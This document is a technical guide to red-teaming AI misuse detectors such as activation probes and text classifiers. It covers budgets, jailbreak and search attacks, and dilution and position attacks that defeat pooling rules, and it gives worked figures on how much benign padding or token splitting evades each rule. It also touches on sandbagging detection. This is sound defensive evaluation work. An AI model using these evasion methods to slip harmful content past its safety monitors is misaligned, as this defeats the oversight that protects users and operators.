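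However, an estimate of the effort an attack takes should also account for work the attacker can copy from others. A skilled team might spend 500 hours finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain, and then post it online, where a novice can copy it without doing any of that work. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by continuing the test after launch and letting testers search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets at prices a novice could afford.

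**Flagged attempts cost more than unflagged ones.** Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the detector flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag, such as the risk of losing an account. Suppose one attack makes 1,000 queries and sets off 500 flags, while a more careful one makes 5,000 queries and sets off 100. If a query costs one cent and a flag costs a dollar, the first attack costs $510 and the second $150. If flags cost nothing, the first costs $10 and the second $50. An evaluator who reports only the total number of queries would call the first attack more efficient, even for a system that bans people quickly.

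Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of the queries in existing attacks on image classifiers were flagged, because nobody had designed the attacks to avoid flags. Their own versions reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed only two or three times as many unflagged queries, but the most extreme needed at least 350 times as many, which would be worthwhile only if a flag were roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as a query. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adds that such attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that this is expensive too. An operator can make these attacks more expensive by limiting how fast each account can send queries.

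The true prices are hard to know, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers apply their own prices. A similar approach would largely settle the dispute about computing power. The evaluator can give attackers a large budget, record the time, cost and outcome of every attempt, and report success as a function of budget. Readers can then look up the result for the budget relevant to them, such as a small one for an operator or a large one for a security researcher.

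Nasr and colleagues' own results show why this is useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and no defence, their search succeeded in every case, and the median case took 13 queries. With one of the four detectors added, it still usually succeeded, but the median successful case took between 21 and 46 queries. To someone with unlimited attempts, that is no obstacle. To an operator who closes accounts after ten flags, it could matter a good deal, depending on how many of those queries the detector flagged. (The search could also see the detectors' scores, so an attacker who sees only flags would probably need more.)

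### Method

Gradient attacks need full access to the model and the detector. They are most worthwhile against activation probes, whose score is a simple function of the model's activations, and they help show the worst case if the detector leaked. They are also slow: one standard method needs about 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work with ordinary text instead.

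Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work. Training takes many attempts, but the model keeps what it has learned, which should help an evaluator with many cases to attack. Progress can be sudden. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' attacker had no success at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and refined them quickly.

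A search attack needs neither gradients nor training, so it is a sensible default. Results vary a lot from run to run, and several independent runs usually find more successful attacks than a single long run. The choice of language model to write the attacks matters at least as much. Across Blandfort and Graham's whole test, the probe missed 49% of the conversations GPT-5 wrote and 4% of those written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. An evaluator who had used only the open model would have thought the probe quite hard to fool. It makes sense to use the best model that attackers can get, and to repeat the test when a better one comes out.

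Attacks in ordinary language are also easier for a developer to learn from and act on than strings of random characters. For instance, GPT-5's attacks showed that the probe raised false alarms about a 99-cent purchase if the customer quoted frightening legal terms.

Human attackers are slower and more expensive than automated methods, but they find attacks that those methods miss. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing injections for AI agents and watching what each agent did. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

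That comparison favors the human attackers, because it sets a crowd against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as one capable person, and the crowd did better largely because its members tried different things. An evaluator should therefore hire several people with different backgrounds before hiring one expert for longer. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and a newer one might do better.

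The contest also shows why the average human success rate is a poor measure. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 24% succeeded with Meta's PromptGuard in place. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference presumably comes from who attempted each version and how often they resubmitted something that worked. Counting the scenarios in which anyone succeeded avoids this problem.

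Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they know best where it might be weak. If an afternoon's work gets past the detector, the developer doesn't need to try anything more elaborate until they have fixed it.

### An example threat model

Suppose a company runs an activation probe on a closed chat model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe blocks the answer whenever it flags a conversation, and the company closes an account after five flags. The company's evaluator might write down the following, using invented figures.

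| Choice | Main test |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with some programming experience and up to $30,000 |
| Goal | Usable answers to 40 harmful tasks, without a flag |
| Knowledge | The published design of the probe, but not its weights, its threshold or the model's weights |
| Feedback | Whether the system blocked the answer, with no score |
| Budget | 10,000 queries, 200 hours and 20 accounts, with 4 hours added for each account lost |
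| Method | Six paid testers with different backgrounds, plus five independent runs of an automated search |
| Record | Tasks completed after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and after 5, 25 and 100 flags |
| Left out | Insiders and stolen weights |
| Second test | The same tasks with full access to the model and probe, and no limit on flags or accounts |

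## Testing what the detector misses by position and timing

The simplest adaptive attacks need no search. An attacker who has read a detector's published design can work out which part of a text counts least towards the score and put the harmful content there. Delayed payloads and window evasion both work this way. It makes sense to test for these attacks before paying anyone to attack the detector, because they take very little skill and a modest grid of positions and lengths covers most of them.

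### What each pooling rule misses

The harmful content a detector misses depends on which tokens it reads and how it pools their scores. These are the common rules and what each tends to miss. As before, sₜ is the score at token t, and n is the number of tokens in the text.

| Rule | Pooled score S | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First N output tokens | (s₁ + … + s_N) / N | Anything after token N |
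| Last token | sₙ | Harm followed by benign text |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | A short harmful passage in a long text, wherever it is |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ | Harm spread so thinly that no single token scores high |
| Rolling mean | the largest Rₜ, where Rₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / k | Harmful bursts much shorter than k tokens, with benign text between them |
| Exponential moving average | the largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | Isolated harmful tokens, if α is small |
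| Attention | a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where aₜ = exp(uₜ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)) | Harm in a very long text, or in tokens that get little weight |

In the rolling mean, k is the window length. In the moving average, α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α makes older values lose weight faster. For each token, an attention probe computes vₜ, which scores how harmful the token looks, and uₜ, which sets how much it should count. The probe learns both from data, so it also learns its pooling rule, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

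Mitra's probe reads only the first five tokens of an answer, so it can stop a bad answer early. But it misses harmful content that starts later, and having it read more tokens only makes the attacker write a longer opening.

A last-token probe misses less than its formula suggests, because a language model's activations at each token depend on everything before it. If the model still represents the harmful request when it reaches the last token, the probe can detect it there. To test how often this happens, Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, used last-token probes trained on plain harmful and benign requests to three open models, then wrapped harmful requests in published jailbreak templates. The probes flagged about 95% of the plain harmful requests. With the templates, they flagged 87% on Mistral, 72% on Llama and 64% on OLMo. Lowering the threshold wasn't a good solution, because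 the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Doda then ran the same probes at every earlier token. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the template, and the probe fired at the request in all 279. However, taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak and every harmless XSTest prompt, and a probe that fires somewhere in every prompt will often fire at the harmful request by chance. Running the same test on harmless requests in the same template would help show whether the probe was responding to harmful content.

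A second method provides better evidence. It compares how the activations change along the prompt with how they change in known harmful and benign prompts. It caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest. So the activations did contain usable evidence of harm before the last token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found another drawback of the last-token score, which was unstable as the model generated text, while the mean and the maximum were stable.

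### A worked example

Suppose an attack has 20 harmful tokens that each score +4, every benign token scores −2, and the threshold is 0. With m benign tokens added, the mean is

S = (80 − 2m) / (20 + m)

which reaches zero at m = 40 and is negative beyond that. The mean therefore misses the attack once there are more than 40 benign tokens, or about two sentences. It makes no difference where the attacker puts them.

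A rolling mean with a window of 16 tokens doesn't have this problem. If the harmful tokens are consecutive, some window contains only harmful tokens and scores +4, however long the rest of the text is. But an attacker can split the harmful tokens up. The table shows how five rules handle four arrangements of the same 20 harmful tokens.

| Arrangement | First 5 tokens | Last token | Mean | Rolling mean | Maximum |
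|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, then 100 benign tokens | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| 100 benign tokens, then harm | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| 50 benign tokens on each side of the harm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Four groups of 5 harmful tokens, with 11 benign tokens between groups | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |

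In the last row, every 16-token window contains exactly 5 harmful tokens, so its mean is (20 − 22) / 16, just below zero. The plain mean catches this arrangement because only 33 of its tokens are benign. A moving average with α = 0.1 catches all four arrangements, but it would miss groups of three harmful tokens with enough benign text around them. Real attackers have less freedom to arrange tokens, since a request cut into five-token pieces is harder for the model to follow.

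Attention pooling makes dilution harder but doesn't prevent it. If uₜ is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for benign ones, each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a benign one. With the same values of +4 and −2, the attacker then needs about 5,900 benign tokens instead of 40. That protects an ordinary chat, but some models now accept prompts of a million tokens, which leaves ample room for the attack.

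*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports the same effect in a real mean-pooled detector. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with two benign sentences appended and 90% of the time with eight.

**The maximum catches every arrangement in the table, but it pays for this in false alarms.** A long text gives the detector more chances to fire, like the repeated checks in Gao's calculation. If each of m independent windows fires with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

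1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If the chance p of a false alarm on each window is 0.00001, a text of 200 windows sets off a false alarm 0.2% of the time, and a text of 100,000 windows 63% of the time. With non-overlapping windows of ten tokens, those texts are 2,000 and a million tokens long. Neighbouring windows in real text resemble each other, so the true rate for long prompts is probably lower, but it still rises with length. Holding false alarms to 1% over 100,000 windows would require a false alarm rate of about one in ten million per window. This would take a higher threshold, which would miss harmful passages that score only moderately high.

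No single threshold therefore works for texts of every length. The false positive rate on short chats is a poor guide to how often a detector of this kind will flag a whole codebase or a long contract.

### Results on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for Google's cyberattack probes. They added short harmful requests to long runs of code repositories, placing each request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. For comparison, they built similar benign prompts from ordinary coding questions; these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where the table notes otherwise, the probes were trained only on short texts, and their thresholds were also set on short texts.

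| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Linear, moving average (α = 0.5) | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

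MultiMax uses several learned sets of weights, called heads. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds up those scores. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average.

On short attacks, the six probes are within about five percentage points of each other, so an evaluator who tested only short attacks would have little reason to prefer one. On long prompts, the mean probe misses nearly every attack, while MultiMax catches them all but flags four out of five harmless codebases. The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate is useful only because its false positive rate stayed near 1%.

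The comparison is slightly unfair to the attention probe, whose threshold was probably too high for long prompts. It flagged none of the long benign prompts, and a lower threshold might have caught many of the attacks. According to the paper's text, this kind of probe flags too much on long prompts, but the paper's results show the opposite. Changing the threshold is unlikely to help a probe that uses the mean, because a few dozen harmful tokens among 900,000 shift the average by far less than the ordinary difference between one codebase and another.

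The selected probe's error rates also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms fifty times as heavily as missed attacks, instead of ten times, the probe's false positive rate on long prompts fell to 0.37% and its miss rate rose to 9.96%.

Training on long prompts repaired the attention probe, so its failure came partly from what it had learned, not only from its formula. But that training cost 22 times as much. Many research probes have not been tested on long texts. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for instance, compares the mean, last-token, rolling and attention rules on texts of at most 1,536 tokens. Such results don't show how well a probe would work if an attacker pasted in a book.

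Testing three positions is a good start, but Kramár and colleagues report a single miss rate for all three. The selected probe may miss 3% of attacks at every position, or 9% at one position and none at the other two. In the second case, an attacker who found the weak position would use it every time.

Long texts also weaken classifiers that read text, even though these have no pooling formula. On the same long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 6% and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of open text classifiers on harmful passages inside Wikipedia articles. As the total length rose from about 250 words to about 32,000, average recall fell by 50 percentage points. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%, so a comparison on short texts alone would have favored the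 classifier that did far worse on long ones.

### Streaming detection

A streaming detector scores the model's answer throughout generation, so a harmless opening alone doesn't help an attacker.

The probe was difficult to train because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had labels for whole exchanges, not for individual tokens. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about fertiliser, and then one turns to explosives and the other to tomatoes. The first is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless". Ordinary training applies each label to every token in the conversation, which pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

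Their remedy has two parts. First, they smooth the scores. During training, the probe's prediction at token t uses Rₜ, the mean of the last 16 scores, so one odd token can't make a harmless exchange look harmful. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked worse. In deployment, they use an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number per conversation.

Second, they change how much each token counts in training. If Lₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, the total penalty is

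L = w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ, where wₜ = exp(Rₜ/T) / (exp(R₁/T) + … + exp(Rₙ/T))

leaving out the first few tokens, which don't yet have a full window behind them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set T, which controls how sharply the weights differ, to 1. A stretch that averages +4 then counts about 400 times as much as one that averages −2. In the conversation about explosives, the probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, provided that it gives a high score once the harmful part arrives. In the conversation about tomatoes, any confident prediction of harm gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. That suits a streaming detector, where one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

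They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. Each part lowered the attack success rate on its own, and using both lowered it most. With activations from every layer of the model, the rate was about 1.4%. The texts in this test had at most 20,000 tokens, so the results can't be compared with those for Google's probes on prompts 45 times as long. A detector that stops at the first flag in effect takes a maximum over time, so its false alarms should accumulate with length in the same way. Anthropic's production system reduces the effect of these false alarms by sending what the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier instead of refusing it.

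**When an answer is streamed, the user may read harmful text before the detector flags it.** Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, and acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. If the dangerous part of a long answer is one paragraph, a flag two paragraphs later comes too late. An evaluator should cut each answer off at the flag and judge only what the user received. Smoothing adds little delay. In the worked example, a moving average with α = 0.1 crosses the threshold at the fourth harmful token. Longer delays come from answers that look harmless until most of the information is out. An operator could hold each passage back briefly before showing it, which would slow the reply.

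Streaming probes can also flag legitimate users by mistake. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that softmax weighting and maximum pooling both let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. A biologist's harmless question shares many words with a dangerous one, and a couple of those words can be enough to trigger a flag. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows rather than using only the highest, and its training penalizes isolated score spikes in benign exchanges. They report that this improved recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming probes.

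Neighbouring windows overlap, so a single passage of 23 tokens can produce all eight. The rule therefore requires a slightly longer harmful passage, not eight separate ones, which is a smaller change for an attacker than "eight windows" suggests. A position test should include passages of about 23 tokens.

He and colleagues also separate probes that can stream from those that need the whole text, and put mean and attention probes in the second group. Kramár and colleagues show, though, that an attention probe can update its score at each new token by keeping running totals. But a probe trained on complete texts may do badly on the first half of one, so an evaluator should test it on partial texts before anyone uses it for streaming.

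### Designing the test

A position test keeps the harmful content fixed and changes only its surroundings. If the wording changes too, recall could drop because the request became milder. The procedure below is based on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, with a few additions.

1. Choose harmful passages that the detector flags when they stand alone. If it misses a passage by itself, moving the passage around shows nothing about position.
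2. Put each passage at the start, a quarter of the way in, halfway, three-quarters of the way in, and at the end.
3. Repeat this at several total lengths, doubling each time up to the longest text that the system accepts.
4. For each text, make a matched benign control by replacing the harmful passage with a harmless one of the same length, topic and format.
5. Use several kinds of surrounding text, such as articles, code and ordinary chat.
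6. Record the score at every token as well as the final verdict.

Combining 40 passages, five positions, eight lengths and three kinds of surrounding text, with a control for each combination, gives 9,600 texts. The probe adds little computation, but the underlying model must first process each text, which takes substantial computing time for the longest ones.

The text around a harmful passage affects how often classifiers catch it. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their test with six classifiers and other fillers. At about 32,000 words, recall was 49% when code surrounded the harmful passage and 27% when real chat did. They also ran every filler passage from Wikipedia through several classifiers beforehand and discarded any that at least one flagged, which keeps stray harmful content out of the benign text. But the remaining filler is unusually easy to recognise as harmless, so false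 positive rates should be measured on unfiltered text.

When recall falls as texts get longer, the cause could be dilution or length itself. Chen and colleagues separated the two by filling the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, which removes the dilution but keeps the length.

| | About 250 words | About 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage among benign text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
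| Copies of the harmful passage throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Recall fell by 51 points in the first case and 18 in the second, so dilution explains most of the loss. The split isn't exact, because a hundred copies of a harmful passage are also more evidence than one. A second experiment supports this explanation. Cutting the text down to the harmful passage raised average recall on six classifiers from 48% to 70%, while cutting it to an equal amount of random benign text lowered recall to 24%.

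A probe's token scores help show why it missed a harmful passage in a long text. If the passage scores as high there as it did alone, the probe detected it, but the pooling rule averaged its score with the lower scores around it, so a different rule may be enough. If the passage scores lower, the surrounding text has changed the activations and the probe needs new training data. The benign control is essential, as Doda's 279 cases showed, because a high score on the harmful passage is weak evidence of detection if a harmless passage in the same place scores just as high.

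Controls also reveal other kinds of detector failure. At 32,000 words, four of the classifiers in LongGuard often gave no readable verdict, in up to 40% of cases. Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong answers, so on harmless texts they appear as false alarms. An evaluator should count unreadable verdicts separately, because their effect on the user depends on whether the operator blocks such texts or lets them through.

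The results should go in a grid that shows recall and the false positive rate for each combination of position and length. An average would hide a weak position, as the single figure from Kramár and colleagues may do. Recall is also worth reporting at two thresholds, the one in service and one reset at each length to give the same false positive rate. If recall is much better with the reset threshold, the operator can fix much of the problem by varying the threshold with length.

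This grid tests the detector alone. A model may ignore a request buried in 30,000 words of code, or answer it badly, so the evaluator should also run the cells where the detector did worst on the live system to get an attack success rate. Delayed payloads in the model's output need the same live test. Splicing a recorded harmful answer onto a benign opening is a quick way to test the detector, but it doesn't show that anyone could get the model to write that text.

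### Harm spread over several turns

An attacker can also split a harmful request across several messages that each look innocent. A detector that scores each message separately will miss this, whatever its pooling rule. A detector that reads the whole conversation might catch it, although averaging over twenty turns dilutes the signal from the turn that matters.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on artificial conversations that begin harmlessly and become openly malicious. The mean-pooled probe missed 63% of them, the attention probe 36% and the selected probe 26%. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the malicious conversations and flagged 20% of the harmless ones, while the selected probe flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The selected probe's windows are ten tokens long, which helps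 it find a short passage in a codebase but not a plan that emerges over several messages.

Some newer probes follow the activations from turn to turn instead. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, starts from the idea that an attack in stages (building trust, changing the subject, asking for more) moves the model's internal state further than an ordinary conversation does. Write hₜ for the activations at the end of turn t. The distance moved in one turn, and the total so far, are

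Dₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ and Cₜ = D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₜ

Kulkarni's probe uses both, along with the average distance per turn, the change in distance since the last turn, and the angle between hₜ and hₜ₋₁. A classifier takes these five numbers and the current activations as input.

On artificial conversations, adding the five numbers raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% false positives. But a probe trained only on artificial conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless real ones. Adding real conversations to the training data largely fixed this. The best probe then caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set, with 2.4% false positives.

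That 89.4% depends heavily on the mix of scripted and real conversations. The detector caught nearly all attacks in one scripted set, but 47% to 71% in real chats, and only 31% to 42% in real chats of more than 20 turns. Kulkarni suggests the rate is lower in long chats because harmless ones also wander, so an attacker's movement stands out less.

Part of the signal may also be the turn number. The total distance Cₜ can only grow, so it partly tracks how many turns have passed. In the artificial attacks, the first openly harmful message came 81% of the way through on average, so a probe could do fairly well by giving later turns higher scores. In the real chats it came 26% of the way through. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the probe's inputs, which improved detection slightly, but Cₜ still carries some of that information. A good control is a harmless conversation with the same number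 of turns and the same changes of subject. The evaluator should also place the same harmful request at turns 2, 8 and 20 and, in separate tests, split it across two, four and eight turns.

Kulkarni tested evasion by editing the activations of harmful turns to bring them closer to those of the turn before. Detection fell below half only after the edits removed 80% to 90% of the movement, so the probe tolerates some loss of signal. But attackers write messages and can't edit activations, and Kulkarni didn't test messages written with the probe in mind, so we don't know how hard it would be for a person to cause that loss.

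**For attacks that unfold over time, the evaluator should also measure when the detector first flags the conversation.** In Kulkarni's original artificial attacks, the probes fired before the first openly harmful message in 22% to 26% of cases. When the average build-up was 6.7 turns instead of 1.9, they did so in 66% to 83%. Even a probe that fired at random would improve with a longer build-up, because it would have more turns in which to fire, though slow attackers may well also be easier to catch early. Testing the probes on harmless conversations of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from the extra turns alone.

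*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how early detectors flag an attack. In its attacks, fragments of a malicious program enter a team of AI agents at different steps and combine only after the last step. A detector trained on complete runs typically first flagged the attack at step 8. One trained on partial runs typically did so at step 1, leaving a median of twelve steps to stop it. Only 0.9% of this second detector's detections came before the first fragment arrived, so it was probably not just reacting to the type of task.

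The detector's false positive rate depended on which runs counted as benign. It was 1.1% for runs with no fragments, but 27.6% when runs where fragments arrived but never combined also counted as benign. An operator would probably want to stop those runs too, so the evaluator should decide before the test whether a failed attack counts as harmful.

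## Testing against search on the detector's own score

A grid of positions and lengths tests attacks that a person can work out from the detector's design. A search can also find weaknesses that nobody predicted, such as in wording or tone.

### The attacker's problem

Let x be an attack and D(x) the score the detector gives it. Let H(x) be 1 if the model completes the harmful task and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's problem is then:

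minimise D(x), subject to H(x) = 1

The attack succeeds if the lowest score the search finds is at or below the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the search produces four variants with these invented scores.

| Variant | Score | Task done? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak | 3.1 | Yes | Flagged |
| Reworded version | 0.9 | Yes | Flagged |
| Disguised version | 0.3 | Yes | Attack succeeds |
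| Cake recipe | −4.0 | No | Harmless |

The search has to use both the detector's score and the model's answer, because it would choose the cake recipe if it used only the score and stop at the published jailbreak if it used only the answer. The operator can also use the lowest score of a working attack to help choose a threshold. Catching the disguised version would require a threshold below 0.3, and the operator can measure how many more benign interactions that would flag.

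Many search methods can't enforce a strict condition, so they minimise a weighted sum instead:

L(x) = T(x) + λ · D(x)

Here T(x) measures how far the model is from doing the task, and λ sets how much the detector's score counts. The search drifts towards harmless text if λ is too large and produces ordinary jailbreaks if it is too small. An evaluator should try several values of λ, then check separately that the finished attack gets the model to do the task and that it keeps the detector's score low, since a low total guarantees neither.

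Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, left the task out of the search. They attacked sets of five probes that look for injected instructions in two small open models, with full access to the models and the probes. A single optimised attack evaded all five probes in 93.91% of cases on Phi-3 and 99.63% on Llama-3. Evading all five on Phi-3 meant getting past a rule much too strict to deploy, since 52% of clean prompts were flagged by at least one probe.

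But these are evasion rates, not attack success rates. When Jahed and Alouani read a sample of the answers, Llama-3 behaved much as it had before, following some of the injected instructions and ignoring others. Phi-3 mostly ignored the user's request and wrote about words in the optimised text. Jahed and Alouani argue that this may still count as a success because the attacker has disrupted the model. That is reasonable if disruption is the goal, but most attackers who plant an instruction want the model to follow it.

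Even reading the answers doesn't always show whether the model followed the injection. In the example they print, the injection asked for a function that squares a number. They describe the model as ignoring all instructions, but its rambling answer about databases contains such a function.

The evaluator also has to check that the attack still performs its task in every setting where the detector is scored. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), which studies models that deliberately underperform on tests, warns that an attack confirmed on one prompt may be inactive on another. If the attack is inactive, the detector's failure to flag it shouldn't count as a miss.

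Kramár and colleagues used a strict version of the task condition. They first had a Gemini model without safety training answer the original harmful request. An attack counted as successful only if it went unflagged and a language-model judge found the answer at least as harmful as that baseline. This excludes attacks that reword a request until it becomes innocent, but it also excludes those that get a slightly weaker, still dangerous answer, so the resulting success rate is probably a little low.

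### Why ordinary jailbreaks are a weak test

Whoever writes an ordinary jailbreak is trying to make the model comply, and the detector's score is whatever it happens to be. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced the MTK detector, points out that optimising for compliance alone produces odd text and unusual activations, which detectors catch easily. Bailey and colleagues found that their better probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. (The probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested did much worse, so even this weak test is not always easy to pass.)

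A detector that stops known types of attack can still fail once the attacker uses its score. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, retrained a text classifier until unseen forms of known attack types succeeded at most 1.6% of the time. A search guided by the classifier's score still got past it on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those 47, the search also succeeded when it could add only ordinary harmless text, so much of the remaining weakness was unrelated to the type of attack the retraining was meant to stop. The harmful request stayed in the text word for word, so the search didn't succeed by making it milder, but Kanwat didn't test whether a model would have answered it.

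The study of underperforming models found a similar drop with a very simple detector that read only the model's text. Its AUROC fell from 0.978 against the original attack to 0.560, barely better than guessing, after the attacker revised the attack twice.

An ordinary jailbreak is still worth running first, because it may succeed. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), an existing attack that ignored the detector's score succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B and 94% of those to Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of them. The paper concludes that an attacker who used the score would be at least as strong, and limits its claims to attackers who don't adapt.

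### What evasion costs the attacker

With full access, Bailey and colleagues could reduce a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of jailbreaks still worked. However, evading detectors made the model worse at a harder task, writing database queries.

That loss of quality is a cost to the attacker, and an evaluator can measure it. Let Q be the quality of the model's answer, such as the share of technical questions it gets right. The cost of evasion is

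cost = (best Q with no detector) − (best Q among attacks the detector doesn't flag)

Measuring it requires a slightly different search, for the best answer that scores below the threshold instead of the answer with the lowest score. A score far below the threshold is no more useful to an attacker than one just below it, so lowering the score further may make the answer worse without helping the attacker.

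Any measured loss of performance is an upper limit on what an attacker must accept, because further searching may find a less damaging disguise. In Anthropic's test on difficult science questions, one disguise lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points and the other by 25. If both evade the detector, a sensible attacker would lose at most 25 points.

How much a disguise weakens an attack also depends on the task. A clumsy disguise may do no harm to an injection that only has to make an agent send one email, but a long technical procedure can fail if the disguise garbles one step. An evaluator who tests only easy requests will probably underestimate how much the detector hinders attackers with difficult ones, and one who tests only difficult requests can just as easily overestimate how much it hinders attackers with easy ones.

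### How repeated tries add up

Suppose that one variant in 40 both gets the task done and goes unflagged. An attacker who writes a request and 20 rewordings of it has 21 tries. If p is the chance that a single try succeeds, the chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds is

P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1/40, this is about 41% for 21 tries and about 92% for 100. A detector that stops 97.5% of attempts can therefore offer little protection against someone who has a few hours to keep trying.

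The evaluator has to count the variants that both work and go unflagged, rather than multiply the two rates. If a quarter of the variants work and a tenth go unflagged, multiplying gives one in 40, but the true share may be much smaller because the variants that work best often look the most harmful.

The formula also assumes that the tries differ. Most detectors give the same text the same score every time, so an attacker has to change the wording to get another chance. Kramár and colleagues warn against adding randomness to a detector's decisions, because an attacker could then resubmit the same text until the detector happened to let it through.

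**Differences between prompts flatten the curve.** The calculation above gives every harmful request the same chance of success. In practice some requests are easy to disguise and others are nearly impossible. If request i has its own chance pᵢ, the average success rate over m requests is

average P(N) = 1 − [(1 − p₁)ᴺ + … + (1 − pₘ)ᴺ] / m

In each row of this table, a single try succeeds 2.5% of the time on average.

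| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 21 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 for every request | 2.5% | 41% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 20 for half the requests, zero for the rest | 2.5% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 5 for a tenth of the requests, 1 in 180 for the rest | 2.5% | 20% | 48% | nearly 100% |

Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, and most later tries go to the hard ones. An evaluator who measured a 2.5% success rate on single tries and applied the simple formula would predict 92% after 100 tries, but the true figure might be about half that.

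The last two rows are almost the same at 100 tries, but one has reached its limit and the other will climb to nearly 100% with more. If a test stops at 100 tries, the average alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Counting the successes on each request helps somewhat, but a request with no successes in 100 tries could have a success chance of zero or of 1 in 180 per try.

Real attacks show this flattening. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier work in which people sampled many variations of a jailbreak for each prompt. The average success rate roughly followed a power law:

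−log(average P(N)) ≈ a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that 10% of requests have succeeded so far and b is 0.5. Four times as many tries would raise the rate to about 32%, and sixteen times as many to 56%. If all requests were equally hard, the same increases would give 34% and 81%. A power law can appear even though the chance of repeated failure on any single prompt shrinks exponentially, because the average includes many prompts with very small chances.

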